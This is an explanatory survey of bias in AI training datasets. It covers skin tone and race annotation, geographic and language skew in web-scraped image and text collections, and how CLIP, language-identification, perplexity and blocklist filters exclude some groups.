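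The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the most widely used scale to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet light. His original four types described white skin, beginning with type I, which always burns and never tans. He later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. Sunburn is a good way to distinguish among pale people, but it hardly separates brown skin from very dark skin because both rarely burn. As a result, four of the six types describe light skin, while most people in Africa and South Asia fall into the other two.

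Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, tested how coarse the Fitzpatrick scale is. They measured the skin of 1,747 volunteers with a calibrated instrument and asked them to rate themselves. Lightness ranged from about 30 to 70, where 0 is black and 100 is white. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units of lightness, so the whole range covered fewer than three steps.

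The individual typology angle replaces the questionnaire with a calculation based on two coordinates of a standard colour system, L\* for lightness and b\* for the scale from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180^\circ}{\pi}$$

Skin with L\* = 60 and b\* = 15 has an angle of arctan(10/15), or about 34°. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British medical study, classes skin as very light from 55°, light from 41°, intermediate from 28°, tan from 10°, brown from −30° and dark below that, which makes this example intermediate. The brown class spans 40°, about three times as much as the light or intermediate class, so the angle's usual classes also divide darker skin coarsely. The original scheme, which *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan* reproduces alongside measurements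 of a large White sample, had no class darker than brown.

Above a lightness of 50, the formula gives yellower skin a lower angle and so counts it as darker, but below 50 it counts yellower skin as lighter. Cook and colleagues found no theoretical support for fixing the reference point at 50 and object that the formula ignores redness. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose recording lightness together with hue, which runs from red to yellow. In two popular face datasets, they found that only 6.3% and 4.7% of faces had skin both dark and yellowish. Recording hue partly answers Kärkkäinen and Joo's objection, because groups with equally light skin can differ in hue.

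The main alternative to Fitzpatrick for human raters is the Monk scale, ten shades chosen by the sociologist Ellis Monk. In Cook and colleagues' self-ratings, one Monk step corresponded to 7.4 units of lightness, half as much as a Fitzpatrick step. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-wrote, reports how annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated 1,515 photographs of 19 people. The median rating was within one step of Monk's own for all but one person. Ratings still varied by region, so the paper recommends ten raters per picture, two from each of five regions, when the lighting is poor or unknown.

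Formulas and human raters make different kinds of error. Cook and colleagues photographed eight people with three cameras on the same day, and one camera's pictures were on average 21.7 units darker than another's. If b\* stayed the same, that difference would move the example above from 34° to −38°, from intermediate to dark. Human raters mostly corrected for the camera, and their ratings shifted by the equivalent of only two to four units. But they rated Black people about two steps darker than White people with the same measured lightness, and raters of every racial group did this. Only two pairs of the people photographed had comparable skin, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. Ratings of skin tone may therefore partly record perceived race.

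### Whether datasets agree about race

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether racial categories with the same names contain the same kinds of people in different datasets. They compared four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) that share the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, once FairFace's East and Southeast Asian categories are merged. They trained a separate ResNet-50 classifier on 80% of the faces in each dataset. Each classifier learned to approximate the rules its dataset's annotators had followed, so running all four on the same face showed where those rules differed.

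The classifiers matched the annotators' labels for 81 to 93% of unused faces from their own dataset, and for an average of 72 to 81% of faces from the other three datasets. Khan and Fu also measured agreement among the four classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The score was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White, so White was the least consistently defined category.

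High agreement could mean that a category is clear or that every dataset uses the same narrow stereotype. To find out which, Khan and Fu collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a category.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
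| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The differences are large, though the samples are small. Khan and Fu suggest that the datasets draw heavily on pictures from the United States, where most Black people have West or Central African ancestry, so the classifiers recognise Gambians as Black but not Ethiopians. That does not explain the results for Filipinos, who are one of the largest Asian groups in the United States. A better summary is that the categories work for people who resemble a common image of each race and fail for people who fall between those images. American categories therefore fit many people poorly, even within the regions the categories name. A dataset could contain equal numbers from all four groups and still include no Ethiopians or Baloch.

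Khan and Fu attribute the disagreement mainly to conflicting labelling rules. As evidence, they split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, despite being trained on less data. But the thirds of a dataset also share sources of photographs, which could make their classifiers behave alike on unfamiliar faces. The experiment therefore shows that the datasets differ, but it does not fully separate the effect of the annotators' rules from that of the choice of pictures.

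### How far two people agree

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. If $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two raters who each used seven categories equally often, but at random, would agree on one picture in seven, or 14%. If they actually agreed on 70%, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 0.65.

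That is close to the figure Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) obtained in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* when they checked their racial labels for people in that web-scraped dataset. To find training pictures, they searched captions for words linked to each of seven groups and kept only the pictures on which three AI models agreed. They then used a classifier trained on these pictures to label the full dataset. It scored 87.4% on pictures held back from training, but that test was easy because the three models had agreed on those pictures too.

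For a harder test, two people labelled 648 images. Agreement (kappa) was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the people and the classifier. The classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did, so it is a reasonable substitute for one annotator, though this doesn't show that its labels are correct. The 0.654 may overstate how well people agree, since the team chose the images to cover the classifier's categories evenly, and Girrbach and colleagues note that other studies found less agreement between people.

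In both comparisons, White, Latino and Middle Eastern people were hard to tell apart, as were East and Southeast Asians. The two people also often disagreed about whether someone was Black or Latino, or Middle Eastern or South Asian. Findings about Middle Eastern people in LAION-400M therefore depend on a category that two careful observers would apply differently.

### The dispute over recording race

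In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that American racial categories arose to rank people and have been redefined whenever necessary to preserve that ranking. For example, in 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was not white, even though he was Caucasian. Benthall and Haynes conclude that a system that uses racial categories reinforces them, even when its purpose is fairness, but that a system that ignores race reproduces existing inequality without anyone noticing.

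They propose using an algorithm to detect segregation directly. It would examine where people live or whom they know, find groups that are cut off from one another, and use those groups instead of races when correcting a model. Hanna and colleagues share the concern about making race seem like a natural fact, but reject this solution. They argue that people would still interpret the new groups as races, and that a measure based on housing may miss how race affects people in courts or hiring. Web photographs pose a more basic problem because they seldom show where the people in them live or whom they know.

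In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and Schiltz (2026) added perceived ethnicity labels to 16,256 images from WIDER-FACE, a popular dataset for training face-detection software. Four broad categories were enough to show that detection was notably worse for Black people, and that leaving Black faces out of training increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. By contrast, the claim that labelled datasets harden racial thinking rests on history, and neither Benthall and Haynes nor Hanna and colleagues measured that effect.

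The evidence favours recording race when the purpose is to find disparities, but a count by race is not always necessary. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of American predictive policing, which found that the software in nine of 13 jurisdictions had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or illegal practices. The source of the data was reason enough to distrust the software, even without a count by race.

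Where race matters, Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of it if possible. A builder could record apparent race and skin tone for the whole dataset and ask a smaller group of volunteers how they identify. If a face detector does worse on Black people under both the observers' labels and the volunteers' own, the gap does not depend on who assigned the category. If the gap disappears among people with the same measured skin tone, the likely cause is how the camera or model handles dark skin, and adding more light-skinned Black faces would not fix it.

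## Collecting and filtering images

Nearly all large image datasets come from the web, because copying a billion pictures costs far less than taking them. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model on such a dataset relies on the web being a fair sample of the world, though dataset builders seldom claim that it is. A scene reaches the dataset only if someone photographs it, someone puts the photograph online beside usable text, and a filter keeps the pair, and each of these steps favours some places over others.

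### Search engines, Flickr and Common Crawl

A search engine returns pictures mostly from popular pages in the language of the query. For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures. ImageNet's builders translated their queries only into Chinese and three European languages, so photographs captioned in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili were unlikely to appear.

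Flickr appeals to dataset builders because its users tag their pictures, choose a licence and often record where they took them. It overrepresents people with a camera, a good internet connection and an interest in photography. Searching for a country by name does not reliably correct this. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) found that when searching for "Chad", 55% of the pictures with coordinates came from the United States, where Chad is a man's name, and only 5% came from Chad.

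The largest datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program copies the address of each image on those pages together with its alt text, a short description attached to the image. Alt text exists so that software can read it aloud to blind visitors, but many site owners write it to rank higher in search engines. The program skips images that have no alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which 22.1% of images had none. A letting agency in Leeds that writes "two-bedroom terraced house in Leeds" as the alt text for every photograph may supply hundreds of image-text pairs, while a landlord in Kano who sends photographs to tenants by WhatsApp supplies none.

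### The first measurements

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used web addresses and surrounding text to work out which countries the pictures in two datasets came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could locate came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. China and India each had about 18% of the world's people at the time, so a sample proportional to population would have had about 18 times as many Chinese pictures and nearly nine times as many Indian ones.

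The second dataset was Open Images, a collection of about 9 million freely licensed pictures. The team could locate roughly 2 million of them, of which 32% came from the United States and 60% from six North American and European countries. Pictures that reveal their location may differ from the rest, but the United States would be overrepresented even if none of the other 7 million pictures came from there. Its share of the whole collection would then be about 7%, compared with its 4% share of the world's population.

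To see whether the skew affected models, Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own communities for labels such as "bridegroom". A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and took others for an academic gown or a priest's vestment. The face influenced the label most in every picture the team checked, so the model's unfamiliarity with embroidered wedding coats, which could plausibly look like armour, may not fully explain the errors.

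"No Classification without Representation" compared photos of grooms from different countries, using a classifier trained on Open Images. The classifier was confident about most American grooms but much less consistent about Ethiopian and Pakistani ones. Workers had found some of the photos through web search, and the researchers had selected the rest with an image classifier. Both methods favour pictures that software already recognises, so the test may well have understated the gap between countries.

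### Countries named in captions

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for web-scraped datasets. They examined the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. The first two come from Common Crawl and the third from Google's own crawlers. For each of 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, cars, beaches, flags and wedding dresses, they took up to a million image-caption pairs from each dataset.

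Web pictures rarely carry coordinates, so the team used captions to work out which country each picture came from. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first picked out any place name. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's place names, and the model used these and the rest of the caption to choose a country. It needed the rest of the caption because Cambridge could be in England or Massachusetts, and "buffalo" usually means the animal rather than the city. On 5,000 hand-labelled LAION captions, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found. A separate classifier then removed pictures that did not show the thing being studied, such as a portrait captioned with the name of the sitter's house.

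Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Dividing each region's share by its share of the world's population gives a representation ratio, which would be 1 if pictures were distributed in proportion to population. The table uses rounded current population shares and averages the three datasets.

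| Place | Share of captions | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 5.2% | 0.57% | 9.1 |
| US, UK and Canada | 48.0% | 5.5% | 8.7 |
| Europe (including the UK) | 32.9% | 9.0% | 3.7 |
| South America | 1.8% | 5.3% | 0.34 |
| Asia | 18.7% | 59% | 0.32 |
| Africa | 3.8% | 19% | 0.20 |

The three English-speaking countries have more than 40 times as many captions per person as Africa. In each of the three datasets, 15 countries supply more than 70% of the located captions, and 12 of those countries are the same in all three. A developer who combines the datasets to get a broader sample will therefore mostly add captions from the same countries.

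Between 55 and 58% of the captions named no place, and the geographic distribution of these images may differ from that of the rest. In Re-LAION, the share of captions without a place was 17% for hotels, 83% for kitchens and 86% for wedding dresses. An American blogger has little reason to write "United States" under a picture of her own kitchen, while a travel writer will mention that a kitchen is in Morocco. If that pattern is common, the table understates the American share.

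Population is also a poor measure for some things, such as beaches, since some countries are landlocked. For eight of the 20, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the captions with its share of a real-world quantity, such as households or coastline. They called a country underrepresented if its share of captions was less than two-thirds of its real share. In Re-LAION, 34% of countries were underrepresented on average, and almost half were for houses. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. Some of the quantities are crude proxies (average elevation for mountains, the value of exports for jewellery), so the figures for houses and roads are more reliable.

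### Europe, English or wealth

Captions in other languages help separate three explanations that people often group together as Eurocentrism. Basu and colleagues machine-translated Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from Re-LAION into English and identified their locations in the same way. The table gives each continent's share of the captions that named a place, leaving out Oceania.

| Language | North America | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa |
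|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Spanish | 18.0% | 40.9% | 11.0% | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| Greek | 20.2% | 47.4% | 21.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Japanese | 14.7% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Hindi | 2.8% | 3.0% | 92.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Europe and North America together make up less than 6% of the places mentioned in Hindi captions, so the skew toward them does not extend across the whole web. Much of the skew in the best-known datasets therefore comes from the decision to use English captions.

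Language cannot be the whole explanation, because English is an official language in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and many other African countries, yet Africa accounts for under 4% of the English captions. Naggita and colleagues also found no link between an African country's official languages and the number of its pictures on Flickr. Wealth probably explains some of the rest. Spanish-speaking South America has more than four times as many people as Spain, but Spanish captions mention Europe far more often than South America. Even if only half of those European captions were about Spain, Spain would have over three times as many captions per person as Spanish-speaking South America.

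The Japanese captions may still reflect Eurocentrism in the narrower sense. When they mention a place outside Asia, it is in Europe or North America about 85% of the time. That could reflect where Japanese tourists can afford to go and which countries Japan trades with, or an idea of which foreign places are worth a picture. Counting captions cannot show which explanation is right. None of the four languages is African, so this test cannot show whether Swahili or Hausa captions would do for Africa what Spanish ones do for South America.

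Basu and colleagues emphasise that the number of captions per country had a correlation of 0.82 with nominal GDP, the total value of what a country produces. This does not show that richer people get more pictures. Total GDP is population multiplied by GDP per head, and in Re-LAION the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per head and 0.26 with population. The much higher correlation with total GDP is probably due in large part to the United States, which has both the largest economy and the most captions. Houses are an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28 with total GDP. Europe supplies 61% of the located house captions, perhaps because British estate agents put so many online.

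A purely economic explanation also fits China poorly, since it had the world's second-largest economy in 2017 but only 1% of the ImageNet pictures. Most Chinese people post their photographs on Chinese platforms with Chinese captions, so an English query will not find them.

### More pictures and more variety

A builder might hope to fix the problem by collecting more pictures from neglected countries, but a large number of pictures can still show very few things. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score. They used CLIP to compute the similarity of every pair among a country's N pictures of, say, roads, put the results in a table K, and took the eigenvalues λ of K/N, which describe how the pictures divide into distinct directions:

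$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The result is the effective number of different pictures. A set of a hundred copies of one photograph scores 1, and a set of fifty copies each of two completely dissimilar photographs scores 2.

Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the rank correlation in Re-LAION averaged only 0.54. Norway appears more often than Mexico, yet its pictures of roads scored 8.8 for variety and Mexico's scored 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show empty roads in fine scenery, while the Mexican ones include people, cars, police and migrants. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a country is portrayed fairly. The measure also depends on CLIP, which may be better at telling apart scenes of a kind that was common in its training data.

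The same team generated 250 pictures for each combination of thing and country with Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early image generator trained on LAION's English pairs. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied. Most generated pictures looked reasonably like a real picture from the right country, but almost none of the real pictures had a close generated match, so the model was repeating a few typical scenes. Its Indian cars looked old and battered, although the Indian cars in the training data varied widely.

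This narrowness appeared on every continent, so it is mainly a weakness of the model (or of prompts as short as "photo of a car in India") and only partly a geographical bias. Moroccan kitchens came out more varied than American ones, with a score of 2.5 against 1.7, even though the sample held 144 Moroccan training pictures and 30,818 American ones. However, some of the Moroccan pictures did not show a kitchen, and these errors raised the score.

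### Who takes the pictures

Naggita and colleagues collected Flickr pictures posted between 2004 and 2022 for all 54 African countries, and compared four of the countries with European ones of similar population. Switzerland had 129,518 pictures with coordinates, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone's 7,303, though each country has between 8 and 9 million people. Some of the pictures from Sierra Leone may also show what visitors found worth photographing. African countries with more internet users had more pictures. So did those with a larger GDP, but that link was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

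The team then took 2,000 located pictures from each of the eight countries and looked up where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners had taken about 73% of the pictures of Sierra Leone and 41% of those of Switzerland. In the full collection the figures were about 81% and 58%, so foreigners took most of the pictures of both countries, but a larger share of Sierra Leone's. The method counts a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs her mother's house as a foreigner, so it somewhat exaggerates how much of the collection shows an outsider's view.

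It is harder to show that foreigners photograph different things. Paid workers answered six yes-or-no questions about each picture, including whether it was taken indoors, in private or in natural surroundings. The answers were almost identical for the African and European sets, and about 90% of the pictures in each showed public places. Naggita and colleagues suggest that similar people may have taken both sets. The questions would also miss most of what matters, such as whether people in a market are shopping or posing for a tourist. With so few private scenes, Flickr is a poor source of pictures of household objects anywhere, and nearly useless for countries with only a few thousand pictures.

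### Accuracy by household income

Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs described earlier, lets researchers test models on scenes that Flickr lacks. DeVries and colleagues used an early version covering 264 homes in 54 countries to test five commercial recognition services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one publicly available model. They counted a result as correct if any of the first five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

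The services mistook a bar of soap in a Nepali home for bread, cheese, cake or some other food, whereas a British photo showed a more familiar object and setting, a pump dispenser beside a sink. Part of the measured gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, since a system that correctly answers "pot" can be marked wrong if the picture is labelled "refrigerator". The national figures, based on about five homes per country, are also much less certain than the pattern by income, which appeared in all six systems.

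The gap persists in newer models. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on English captions and tested it on Dollar Street. It recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% in those with incomes of about $2,000 or more. These figures can't show whether recognition has become more unequal since 2019, because the SigLIP test counted only one guess per picture and used different income groups. In 2025, Nwatu and colleagues still found such a gap with CLIP.

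Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, showed general-purpose models 100 pictures from each of 211 countries and asked where each picture came from. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several openly available ones. Average accuracy was highest for South Asia, at 49.1%, followed by East Asia at 43.6% and North America at 41.9%. It was only 30.9% for Western Europe, 11.8% for Central Africa and 11.1% for Central America.

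These results do not divide simply between the West and the rest of the world. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the models favour a few countries that are common in their training data, such as India and the United States. A distinctive script on shop signs can also make a country easy to identify, while Caribbean islands are easy to confuse with one another. South Asia's high score does not show that the models would recognise soap in a poor Nepali kitchen, because that is a different skill from naming a country. The low scores for Central Africa are harder to dismiss, because even when the models chose between the correct country and four others picked at random, they were right 68% of the time there, compared with 86% in South Asia.

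### The CLIP filter

Much alt text does not describe its image, so builders of web-scraped datasets need a way to discard mismatched pairs. They usually run OpenAI's CLIP on every pair and keep those whose cosine similarity between image and text reaches a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English pairs in LAION-5B. LAION-5B started from about 50 billion pairs, and filtering removed roughly nine out of ten. DataComp, a research competition in data filtering, kept the best-scoring 30% of its 12.8 billion pairs.

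This step can remove accurate descriptions, even though it seems to check only for accuracy, because the scores come from CLIP, which learned from English captions gathered with a list of English search terms. Suppose a picture of a Nigerian couple has the alt text "Tunde and Bisi in aso oke", which names the handwoven cloth they are wearing, and scores 0.24, while a stock photograph with the text "bride in white dress holding bouquet" scores 0.33. (Both scores are invented.) Both descriptions are accurate, but LAION would keep only the stock photograph at either of its thresholds.

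Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared how often different kinds passed. English made up 35.5% of the captions and passed 48% of the time. The overall pass rate was 30%, so about 20% of the captions in other languages must have passed, and the English share must have risen to about 57%. Languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates. Languages that were rarer before filtering generally lost a larger share of their captions, a pattern that Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

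Websites with the national domains of non-Western countries also passed less often, as did those countries' news sites. Language seems to explain most of this. When the team looked only at English captions, the differences between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some non-Western sites passed at high rates. Pass rates also varied greatly by type of website. Stock photo agencies had by far the highest rate, presumably because they write plain, literal captions to sell pictures. The filtered dataset therefore has a larger share of posed commercial photographs than the web had.

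To compare results by race, the team took about 11,000 pictures with a single face and used CLIP to match each face to the most similar ones in a database of people who had reported their own race. Faces matched to Black people passed the filter most often, followed by those matched to Latino, White and Asian people. White faces made up 66.8% of those matched before filtering and remained a majority afterwards, but the filter did not add to that majority at the expense of Black people. The matching is uncertain, especially for Latina women, whom it identified correctly only 65% of the time in a check. It also relies on CLIP, the model under examination.

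Filtering can change how a group appears even when its share of the dataset hardly changes. Captions with the word "Asian" or "Latina" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues connect this to the sexualised portrayal of Asian and Latina women in American media. They caution that none of their comparisons prove that CLIP penalises a group as such, because different groups may appear on different kinds of websites, some of which have better alt text.

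### Keeping only English captions

Many builders go further and discard every caption that isn't in English. Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect by training SigLIP models on three versions of a private web collection: only the image-caption pairs with English captions, the pairs in all languages, and the pairs in all languages with their captions machine-translated into English. Every model got the same amount of training, 10 billion pairs. The table compares the English-only version with the translated one, with accuracy averaged over three training runs.

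| Test | English only | All, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |

The model trained only on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, the average gain from including other languages was small, but it was larger for images from poor households, and the gap between the lowest and highest income groups fell from 32.5 to 27.4 points. More than four-fifths of the gap remained, so discarding other languages widens the gap but is not its main cause. When the captions were left untranslated, the improvement on Dollar Street was only 0.3 points, probably because the test questions were in English.

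The loss on ImageNet helps explain why English-only filtering became standard. LAION and DataComp justified their filters by the accuracy of the resulting models on tests such as ImageNet. Nearly half of the ImageNet pictures whose location can be identified come from the United States, so a filter that discards images from other countries can raise the score and look like an improvement in quality.

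Builders can reduce the trade-off by combining worldwide and English data. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on the translated worldwide data for the first five-sixths of its training and on English pairs for the rest. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet, at 70.3%, and scored 2 points higher on landmarks. A model trained on an equal mix from the start scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet and 4.5 points higher on landmarks. The equal mix is better for most purposes, but it requires training a new model from scratch, which took the team more than 12 times as much training as adding a short final phase to an existing model.

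## Collecting and filtering text

Language models learn mostly from the same web archive as many image models. Developers add books, encyclopedia articles and computer code, and run the web pages through a series of filters. Many of these filters treat edited standard English, the kind used in newspapers and encyclopedias, as a mark of quality. This helps remove boilerplate, spam and pornography, which make up much of the web and seldom contain edited prose. But it can also remove useful pages that don't resemble Wikipedia, and can exclude more writing by some groups of people than by others.

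### Where the text comes from

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a new archive of more than two billion web pages about once a month. Its crawler prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links, so it is more likely to miss a site that few others link to. The Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of these archives.

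OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on a typical mixture. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives its composition as 60% Common Crawl, 22% web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% English Wikipedia. Common Crawl puts its own share above 80%. The two figures can both be right because OpenAI drew disproportionately often on the smaller collections, which it believed were better.

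Later builders added code, usually from the site GitHub, where programmers mostly write comments in English. Some also add text generated by other models. Such text made up about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) used to train Microsoft's Phi-4, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026).

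A fairly narrow group of people writes the collections that dataset builders value most. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the websites in an open copy of the Reddit-based collection supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are American presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

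### Languages and their speakers

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in a Common Crawl archive from March 2026. Dividing that share by the percentage of the world's people who speak the language gives the representation ratio used earlier for regions. English has at least 1.5 billion speakers, or 18.3% of about 8.2 billion people, and 41.06% of the pages, so its ratio is 2.2. Tamil has 85 million speakers, or 1.04% of the world's people, but only 0.049% of the pages, so its ratio is 0.05. English therefore has about 47 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil.

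| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 8.4 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | 4.2 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 3.8 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 3.6 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.02 |

Japanese has a higher ratio than English, which suggests that wealth and internet access matter as well as European origin. But the order depends on who counts as a speaker. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* notes that some sources count only native speakers, while others include people who learned the language later. The table counts both groups. If it counted only native speakers, English would have roughly 390 million speakers and a ratio of nearly 9, while Tamil's ratio would hardly change.

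Some of Tamil's shortfall may be due to speakers choosing to write in English, as many Filipinos do online. Burkert and colleagues also warn that language-identification software probably undercounts several languages with non-Latin scripts. Kinyarwanda uses the Latin alphabet and has an even lower ratio than Tamil, so script cannot be the whole explanation.

The crawl itself may add to the skew. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts English at about 20% of the web, half its share of Common Crawl. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5%, but counts websites rather than pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English and now asks volunteers to suggest sites in other languages. In roughly the first year, 67 people supplied about 4,700 addresses. The crawler can follow links from these to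 many more pages, but 4,700 is tiny beside an archive of two billion pages.

English-language text also comes from only some of the places where people speak English. Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 pages from C4, an English collection made from Common Crawl. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. About 27 were hosted in Nigeria, or 0.03% of the American total, though more than 100 million Nigerians speak English. Many Nigerian sites probably rent servers abroad, so Nigeria's true share must be higher, but no one has measured by how much.

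### Language identification

The first filter sorts pages by language. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognises 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak, so a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. *GlotCC* (2024) introduces a better detector, with more than 2,000 labels, and uses it to build a web collection for minority languages. In the 653 single-language collections checked for the paper, an average of 93% of the text was in the right language.

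Builders of English collections also set a minimum score for the language detector. C4's builders at Google kept only pages that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. A page that switches between English and Tamil could easily score lower than that, and so could one in a dialect that was rare in the detector's training data. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety with its own grammatical rules. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that language detectors gave it lower scores than the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

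A related filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each of a text's N words a probability p, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a language model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Dataset builders discard pages with high perplexity, which are often garbled, but perplexity is also high when the model has seen little text of that kind. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of web pages and images in Indian languages, reports that perplexity filters based on English removed a disproportionate amount of text in Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Dravidian languages such as Tamil. Builders can avoid this by using a separate reference model for each language, if there is enough clean text to train it.

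### The C4 blocklist

Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 web crawl to train its T5 model. It filtered the text with simple rules about length and punctuation, and removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine. It contains "sex" as well as slurs, including a form of the N-word that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

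Dodge and colleagues compared C4, which had 365 million pages, with a version made without the blocklist, which had 395 million. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law and politics.

Dodge and colleagues then asked whose English the list removed. Web pages seldom state the author's race, so they used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model used US census data on race to learn which words are typical of places where different groups live. It estimates how likely a text is to be in each of four kinds of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most probable kind.

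| Kind of English | Removal rate | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Deas and colleagues later repeated the count with the same model. They found 447,032 pages of African American English without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%.

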